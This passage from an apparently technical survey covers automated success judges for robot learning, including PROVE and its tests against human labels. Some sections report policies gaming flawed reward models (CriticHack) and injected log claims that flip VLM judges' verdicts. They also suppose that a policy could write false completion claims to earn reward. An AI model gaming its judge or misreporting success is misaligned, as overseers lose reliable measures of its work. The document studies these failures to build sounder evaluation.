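Guan and colleagues also used the judge to select which attempts the controller should learn from. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge and the same low camera, 15.4 per cent of final attempts left the cube on the table behind the tray, and 75.8 per cent succeeded. For comparison, they shuffled the judge's verdicts separately among the real successes and the real failures, which kept the number of errors of each kind but made them random. With the shuffled verdicts, 1.2 per cent of final attempts left the cube behind the tray, and 92.8 per cent succeeded. Consistent errors did more harm than random ones because the controller kept learning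 from the same type of failure. The difference was clear in four of eight combinations of judge, task and camera.

Raising the judge's cut-off increased the final success rate by about 11 points in three combinations. In a stacking task, however, a cut-off of 0.995 discarded about two thirds of the successes in a separate test set, and the final success rate fell from 91.4 to 72.8 per cent. Checking each accepted attempt with a second camera worked more reliably. It gave final success rates between 93.8 and 97.4 per cent in all eight combinations, compared with 97.0 per cent when the simulator chose the attempts.

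A policy that learns directly from a judge's scores can also learn to score higher without doing the task. *CriticHack* (Li et al., 2026) used a learned reward with an overall AUROC of 0.81. Its AUROC was only 0.37 for distinguishing successes from attempts with the wrong object, so wrong-object attempts usually scored higher than successes. Training with this reward raised task success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training with the simulator's success signal raised task success without significantly increasing wrong-object failures.

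An imperfect reward model can still improve a robot's performance a lot, as long as its errors don't make some failure more rewarding than success. Li and colleagues report that training with RoboReward-8B, which averages only 0.62 on FailBench, raised a real robot's success at picking and placing from 5 to 50 per cent. Human rewards raised it to 75 per cent. For opening a drawer, success rose from 10 to 80 per cent with the model's rewards and to 90 per cent with human rewards.

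A robot's memory can preserve false successes as well. In another case from the survey, an AI agent practising simulated robot tasks had to build its own success detector, which it calibrated on 16 episodes. The detector then declared 699 successes, 91 per cent of them wrongly. Each declared success ended an attempt and went into the agent's memory as a fact. The agent's final score was 4.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two other runs with the same setup.

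### Text that sways the verdict

A judge may also receive text from the robot's software, which can be wrong. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed three VLMs short clips of a robot moving away from its goal. They used only clips where the model judged the direction correctly from the pictures, both forwards and in reverse. They then added either a line claiming the robot was making progress or a neutral line about how the camera had recorded the frames.

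| Judge | Clips | Verdicts changed by the false line | Verdicts changed by the neutral line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 |

A one-line warning that the log might be inaccurate reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's changed verdicts from 32 to 1. But the warning also stopped Gemini from benefiting from correct logs.

Zhao and Yang next had another model write eight claims that the task was complete, and tried them in order until one changed the judge's verdict. The claims changed 37 of Qwen's 73 correct verdicts, compared with 7 for unrelated lines. They had no detectable effect on Gemini. A policy that earns rewards from a judge and can write its own log might learn to make such claims. But the models in this study judged progress within a clip, not final success, and they used low-detail images with little or no reasoning.

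Changing the wording of the instruction can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-5.1 scored the same recordings with several paraphrases of the instruction. When the paraphrases replaced individual words, 15.3 per cent of recordings counted as a failure under one version and a success under another. When the paraphrases switched between describing the action and describing the goal, 30.0 per cent did.

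A judge needs some text besides the original instruction, such as the user's answer to a question from the robot. The judge should rely on that answer because it determines what counts as success. The robot's log contains only the robot's claim that it succeeded, so the judge should check the log against the pictures.

### False successes in multi-step tasks

In a task with several steps, a robot that wrongly believes it has picked up a cup may carry an empty gripper to the cupboard. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, model how much a judge helps a robot that checks each step and retries when the judge reports a failure. They use a single accuracy for the judge. With separate rates for the two kinds of error, the probability of completing a step within k attempts is

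p* = p × t × (1 − rᵏ) ÷ (1 − r), where r = p × (1 − t) + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

Here p is the chance that one attempt at the step succeeds, t is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts, f is the share of failed attempts that it accepts, and r is the chance that its verdict triggers another attempt. If the judge accepts a failed attempt, the step ends and the task fails. The table uses p = 0.8 and allows up to five attempts at each of five steps.

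| Judge | Successes passed (%) | Failures passed (%) | Five-step tasks completed (%) | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy measured by Wang and colleagues | 93 | 7 | 91 | 1.3 |
| Lenient prompt | 90 | 26 | 70 | 1.3 |
| Strict prompt | 68.8 | 0 | 91 | 1.8 |

Even the lenient judge more than doubles the share of completed tasks, but it still passes a failed step in about 30 per cent of tasks. The strict judge does as well as the more accurate one but requires more attempts. This works only if repeating a finished step does no harm, which isn't true of salting soup, for example. The formula also treats each verdict as independent, so a judge that always rejects the same kind of success would help less than the table indicates.

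Wang and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on 90 moments from recordings of three real robots. The judge was right about 84 of them, and its six errors were all false successes, on 2 of 30 failed actions and 4 of 30 unfinished ones. It received a written description of what the scene should look like after each action, but none of the robot's reasoning or claims. The researchers didn't test the judge without the description, so the description's effect is unknown, though PROVE's developers ran a controlled test of a similar idea.

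False successes do less damage if the robot can detect them later. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied robots in which a VLM gives short commands to a second model that moves the arms. A success detector determines when each command is complete, and the VLM then looks at the scene again before giving the next one. In simulation, this detector worked better than a fixed timer or a predicted duration, particularly in longer tasks. The system tolerated moderate detector error, but its performance fell considerably when the error was high.

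The second look may explain this tolerance. If the detector wrongly reports that the cup is in the cupboard, the VLM can see the cup on the counter and repeat the command. Wang and colleagues' formula, by contrast, has no way to correct a false success. The second look won't help, though, if the VLM and the detector use the same loose criterion.

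## PROVE: fixing the criterion before looking at the outcome

The FailBench model that judged the toy at the mouth of the drawer a success had pictures of the result before it reasoned about what counted as "in". PROVE (November 2026), a method by Lyu and colleagues, requires a vision-language model to write down such criteria before it receives any picture of the outcome.

### From an instruction to fixed conditions

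The same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, performs every step, with different prompts. It first receives only the instruction and writes one to four conditions that must hold at the end. It then receives three camera views of the scene before the attempt, with close-ups of the target object, and uses them to remove conditions that the scene already satisfies or the instruction doesn't require, and to describe the object more precisely.

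In the third stage, an image generator edits the picture of the initial scene to show a plausible result. The model uses this goal image to make the conditions more exact, for example by requiring an object to be fully inside a cabinet, supported and released. The conditions can't change after that.

Lyu and colleagues publish the conditions for "Turn on the toaster oven by setting the timer".

| Condition | From the instruction | After the initial scene | After the goal image |
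|---|---|---|---|
| The timer is not at zero | Required | Required | Required |
| The control is in the "on" position | Required | Required | Required |
| The power light is lit | Required | Required | Removed |
| The door is closed | Required | Removed | Removed |

To check an attempt, the model receives the instruction, the two remaining conditions and 18 images of the attempt's last second, taken at six moments by three cameras. It doesn't receive the goal image again. Both conditions need positive confirmation, so if the gripper hides the timer in every image, the correct verdict under these rules is failure. This is the opposite of the tendency in FailBench to presume success.

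Removing a condition that the scene already satisfies is risky because nothing checks whether it still holds afterwards. In this example, if the toaster oven's door was closed at the start and the robot knocked it open, the two remaining conditions would not detect the change.

The close-ups rely on the simulator to identify the target object, so PROVE doesn't have to work out which mug the user meant when two fit the instruction. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an object detector or a photograph could provide this information on a real robot, but they haven't tested either.

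### Agreement with people on 6,500 attempts

The main test uses the 65 atomic tasks in *RoboCasa365*, which each require a single skill, such as closing a door or moving an object to a counter. The policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1 made ten attempts at each task in each of ten scenes. A human annotator labelled 3,762 of the 6,500 attempts as successes and 2,738 as failures. The table compares these labels with verdicts from the benchmark's own predicates, several versions of PROVE, and GPT-6.1 Sol judging directly from the instruction and final images.

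| Judge | Agreement with human labels (%) | Failures passed (%) | Successes rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicates | 69.09 | 22.32 | 37.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly | 86.12 | 14.50 | 13.42 |
| Conditions from the instruction | 82.52 | 17.02 | 17.81 |
| Conditions after the initial scene | 87.89 | 18.01 | 7.81 |
| Conditions after the goal image (PROVE) | 96.83 | 5.84 | 1.22 |
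| PROVE, with the goal image also shown during checking | 90.42 | 13.26 | 6.91 |
| PROVE, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the model | 96.88 | 5.81 | 1.17 |

The predicates make some mistakes that are obvious in the pictures. They accept a mug lying on its side under the coffee dispenser, because they test only that the mug is near the dispenser and the gripper is away. When the instruction is to lower the heat under a kettle, they accept a knob that the robot turned up, because its setting is still in the low range.

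Adding the initial scene mainly reduces false rejections, from 670 to 294. Most of the 670 came from requirements the model had invented, such as closing a cabinet that was already open. False successes rise slightly, from 466 to 493, as expected when a judge drops conditions.

The goal image then reduces false successes from 493 to 160. A picture of a finished arrangement can suggest how far inside a cabinet an object should be, which a picture of the room before the attempt can't show. False rejections also fall, from 294 to 46, so this stage corrects excessive requirements as well as missing ones. In the toaster oven example, this stage only removes a condition.

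### Why the goal image hurts during checking

Showing the goal image again during checking lowers agreement from 96.83 to 90.42 per cent, although the written conditions are the same. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that the image shows only one valid outcome, so the judge probably penalizes the others. This is the usual problem with using goal photographs as success tests.

The explanation fits the rise in false rejections from 46 to 260, but false successes also rise, from 160 to 363. A picture that only made the judge stricter would not increase false successes. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the picture also distracts from the final frames. The model may sometimes treat details of the generated picture as though they were in the recording.

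When the conditions came only from the instruction and the initial scene, however, adding the goal image to the checking step reduced false successes from 493 to 382 but raised false rejections from 294 to 706. The image apparently supplied some of the missing detail about the result. Generated images can also contain errors. One had an extra handle on the edge of a fridge door, and another replaced a piece of food with a copy of a different one.

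### How much an unclear criterion costs

The same model judges the same final images with all three sets of conditions. It makes 1,136 errors with conditions based on the instruction alone and 206 with the final conditions. Sharpening the criterion removes 930 errors, or about four in five, and raises agreement by 14.3 percentage points. Better evidence of the outcome can't explain this improvement, since the images don't change. This is the most direct measurement so far of how much an unclear criterion reduces an automatic judge's accuracy.

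Some of the 930 errors may have another cause. A condition such as "the mug stands upright under the nozzle" specifies the criterion and also identifies which detail the model should look for. A precise description of the target object may likewise help the model find it. The model can also revise its text at each later stage, and the paper includes neither a version that revises the conditions without a new picture nor a judge that can change them after receiving the final images. Fixing the conditions beforehand plausibly prevents the judge from adapting its standard to the result, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

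GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement from 86.12 to 96.88 per cent is less clean evidence, because the direct judge used a different prompt and didn't receive the task-specific rules in PROVE's condition-writing prompts. Comparing models within PROVE is more informative. GPT-6.1 Sol makes 203 errors there and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B makes 206, so a stronger model adds very little on these tasks once the conditions are precise.

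Most of the remaining errors seem to come from unclear evidence. Of Qwen's 206 errors, 157 involve just five of the 65 actions: turning on a kettle or microwave, and closing a fridge, a dishwasher or a blender lid. Each action has 100 attempts, and PROVE is wrong on about 31 per cent of the attempts at these five actions and 0.8 per cent of those at the other 60. The final images often don't clearly show a brief activation, a hidden contact or a gap of a few millimetres. The criterion can also be unclear when there is a gap, because someone has to decide how small it must be for the fridge to count as closed.

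### One annotator's standard

One primary human annotator labelled the attempts, following a fixed rubric for physical completion. The annotator judged each attempt from the instruction, the initial scene and the final images, and could replay the whole attempt in ambiguous cases. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 random attempts and agreed with the first on 95.4 per cent of them. If both accepted about 58 per cent of attempts, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.91, which is high.

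PROVE thus agrees with the first annotator slightly more often than the second annotator does. This doesn't show that it judges better than a person, since its standard may be closer to the first annotator's. The paper includes neither the task-specific rules in PROVE's prompts nor the annotators' full rubric. If the rules and the rubric overlap, that explains part of the agreement. But the instruction-only version received the same rules, so they don't explain the improvement between stages.

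The rubric also replaces the user's own judgment of success. PROVE adapts its conditions to the scene, but it has no information about what a particular person wants, and nobody checked whether different users would accept different results. This probably matters little for closing a fridge. But if the task is to put a cup away, PROVE could write very precise conditions for placing it in the cupboard when the user wanted it on the hook.

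The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and all its tests take place in one simulator. Its main test, unlike those of FailBench and RoboJev, keeps the ambiguous attempts, so the 96.83 per cent includes hard cases. That score still depends on the tasks being short and the instructions fairly concrete.

### Four policies rescored

Lyu and colleagues also ran four other policies from the same 6,500 starting scenes and compared PROVE's verdicts with the predicates' verdicts. When the two verdicts differed, annotators watched the video without knowing either one and decided whether the robot had succeeded.

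| Policy | Success by predicates (%) | Success by PROVE (%) | Disagreements | Reviewers sided with PROVE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.75 | 46.29 | 2,956 | 95.7 |
| RLDX-1 | 69.98 | 40.11 | 2,242 | 94.8 |
| PRTS | 66.08 | 43.91 | 2,637 | 95.9 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.06 | 41.12 | 842 | 94.8 |

The reviewers sided with PROVE in 8,280 of its 8,677 disagreements with the predicates, or 95.42 per cent. This is consistent with the main test, where the predicates made 2,009 errors and PROVE made 206. PROVE was therefore right in 91 to 100 per cent of their disagreements in that test, depending on how many errors they shared. The reviewers couldn't find attempts that both methods judged wrongly, because nobody rechecked the cases where the two agreed.

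PROVE's verdicts move RLDX-1 from second place to last and PRTS from third to second. PRTS's lead over RLDX-1 is fairly secure, because PRTS would still have 21 more successes even if every correction by the reviewers lowered its score and raised RLDX-1's. The order of the last two is less certain, because GR00T N1.5 leads RLDX-1 by only 66 successes and the reviewers overruled PROVE on 117 of RLDX-1's attempts and 44 of GR00T N1.5's.

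### Partial credit for unmet conditions

PROVE takes about ten seconds per attempt, not counting the time to generate the goal image. That is too slow for training a policy on thousands of attempts, so Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller model, PROVE-Lite, to reproduce PROVE's verdicts. PROVE-Lite takes 0.27 seconds per attempt and matches the human labels on 91.20 per cent of the 6,500 attempts.

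PROVE-Lite uses a fixed list of conditions for each action and receives no picture of the initial scene. It passes 6.21 per cent of failures, almost the same share as PROVE, but rejects 10.69 per cent of successes, compared with PROVE's 1.22 per cent. In PROVE too, the initial scene mainly prevented false rejections. Some tasks can't be judged reliably without it. For example, a final picture of a stove knob doesn't show whether the robot lowered the heat.

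Besides the verdict, PROVE-Lite describes the final state for each condition, such as "closed", "gap" or "open" for a door. Each description has a fixed penalty d between 0 and 1, and each condition has a weight w. The reward in training is

completion = 1 − Σ w × d, over all conditions

reward = 0.8 × S + 0.2 × completion,

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An open fridge door has a penalty of 1, so the reward is 0. A narrow gap has a penalty of 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A closed door gives 1.

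When the task is to put an object in a cabinet, the condition that the object is inside has a weight of 0.7, and the condition that it rests stably has a weight of 0.3. An object resting stably across the cabinet's rim gets a penalty of 0.6 on the first condition and none on the second. Completion is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the reward is 0.116.

A graded reward lets a robot learn from a near miss, but it doesn't settle a borderline case. If one user considers a door closed when a narrow gap remains and another doesn't, the right reward is still 1 for the first user and 0.14 for the second. The researchers chose the penalties and weights, so the reward also reflects their view of what matters.

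They tested the reward on 15 actions, starting from an existing policy. The table gives the average success rate over 1,200 test attempts for each version.

| Reward used in training | Success by PROVE (%) | Success by predicates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.17 | 50.58 |
| Simulator predicates | 52.00 | 52.67 |
| PROVE-Lite, success or failure only | 54.58 | 54.08 |
| PROVE-Lite, graded | 56.58 | 56.83 |

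The paper's main results use PROVE as the judge. This isn't an independent test, because PROVE-Lite was trained on PROVE's verdicts and a policy could benefit from mistakes the two share. The predicates show nearly the same gains, so shared mistakes are less likely to be the whole explanation. But people didn't judge these attempts, and by PROVE's count the graded reward's advantage over the simple one is only 24 successes out of 1,200.

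### The conflict with SimAudit

On RoboCasa365, Song and colleagues' repaired checkers changed at most 6.1 per cent of the verdicts for any policy and lowered Xiaomi-Robotics-1's success rate. The human labels in Lyu and colleagues' test imply that the same policy's success rate should instead be higher. The predicates accepted 2,975 attempts, or 45.8 per cent, while the annotator accepted 57.9 per cent.

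| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on RoboCasa365 | SimAudit's repaired checkers (%) | Lyu and colleagues' human labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success by the original predicates | 38.2 | 45.8 |
| Success by the new standard | 34.8 | 57.9 |
| All verdicts that change | 6.1 | 30.9 |
| Original successes that become failures | 12.5 | 20.5 |
| Original failures that become successes | 2.2 | 39.7 |

The two studies differ moderately on attempts that the predicates accept but much more on attempts that they reject, so an explanation has to account mainly for false rejections.

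The tasks are different, but Song and colleagues rescored only tasks with known defects, which should have made their figure larger. But they repaired only the defects SimAudit found, so 6.1 per cent doesn't include errors it missed. The audit may also have covered few of the 65 atomic tasks, so many false rejections could come from checkers it never examined.

PROVE also judges the last second, whereas the original and repaired checkers can accept a result that the robot later undoes. This could explain why the predicates overrate the four other policies, but not why they underrate Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Lyu and colleagues don't say when they recorded the predicates' verdicts. Testing the predicates only at the end would have made rejections more common, because a robot that briefly satisfied them earlier would have received no credit.

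A difference in the rubrics could produce false rejections more directly. Some of the predicates require the gripper to be away from the object, while PROVE's prompts explicitly do not require the arm to retreat. A cup standing on the counter with the open gripper beside it would pass under PROVE's prompts but fail those predicates. But this difference should affect other policies too. If PROVE's verdicts are used to identify successes, the predicates reject only 1.2 per cent of GR00T N1.5's, 5 to 6 per cent of RLDX-1's and Awomo-0.5I's, and 21 per cent of PRTS's. If human labels are used, they reject 37.2 per cent of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's. The policies may finish their movements differently, but Lyu and colleagues don't report whether this explains the different rejection rates.

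Published results suggest that something unusual happened in the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 run. *Axiom-0* (2026), a paper about another robot policy, reproduces the benchmark's October 2026 leaderboard, which covers 18 of the 65 atomic tasks.

| Policy | Predicates, leaderboard, 18 tasks (%) | Predicates, Lyu and colleagues, 65 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2 | 45.8 |
| RLDX-1 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
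| PRTS | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 50.7 | 53.1 |

Three of the policies have similar scores in both columns, so the additional tasks don't seem to be harder in general. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would have to succeed on only about 33 per cent of attempts at the other 47 tasks to average 45.8 per cent. The policy's developers reported the 80.2 per cent themselves, in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), but Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, independently measured about 82 per cent on the same 18 tasks, with four attempts at each.

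If the predicates had also accepted about 80 per cent of the attempts in Lyu and colleagues' run, they would have overrated the policy by about 22 points. That error would be in the same direction as the errors in SimAudit and the four rescored policies. A faulty policy setup could explain the low success rate, but not why the predicates rejected 1,398 attempts that the annotator accepted.

Shen and colleagues also provide indirect evidence against so many false rejections. They used simulator records and images from three cameras to review 193 attempts by Xiaomi-Robotics-1 that the predicates had rejected. If 39.7 per cent had really been successes, about 77 of the 193 should have looked successful, but the published categories cover only kinds of failure and attempts that ran out of time. However, the researchers were looking for the causes of failure, not testing the predicates, and their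 sample included longer tasks.

The low predicate score for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and the large number of false rejections therefore remain unexplained. Running SimAudit's repaired checkers on the same 6,500 attempts, and recording the verdict at every step, would show whether the conditions or the timing caused them. Until then, it is uncertain whether the predicates' 69.09 per cent agreement is representative of RoboCasa365's checkers in general. The improvement from 82.52 to 96.83 per cent doesn't depend on the predicates, because it is measured by comparing PROVE's own verdicts with the human labels.
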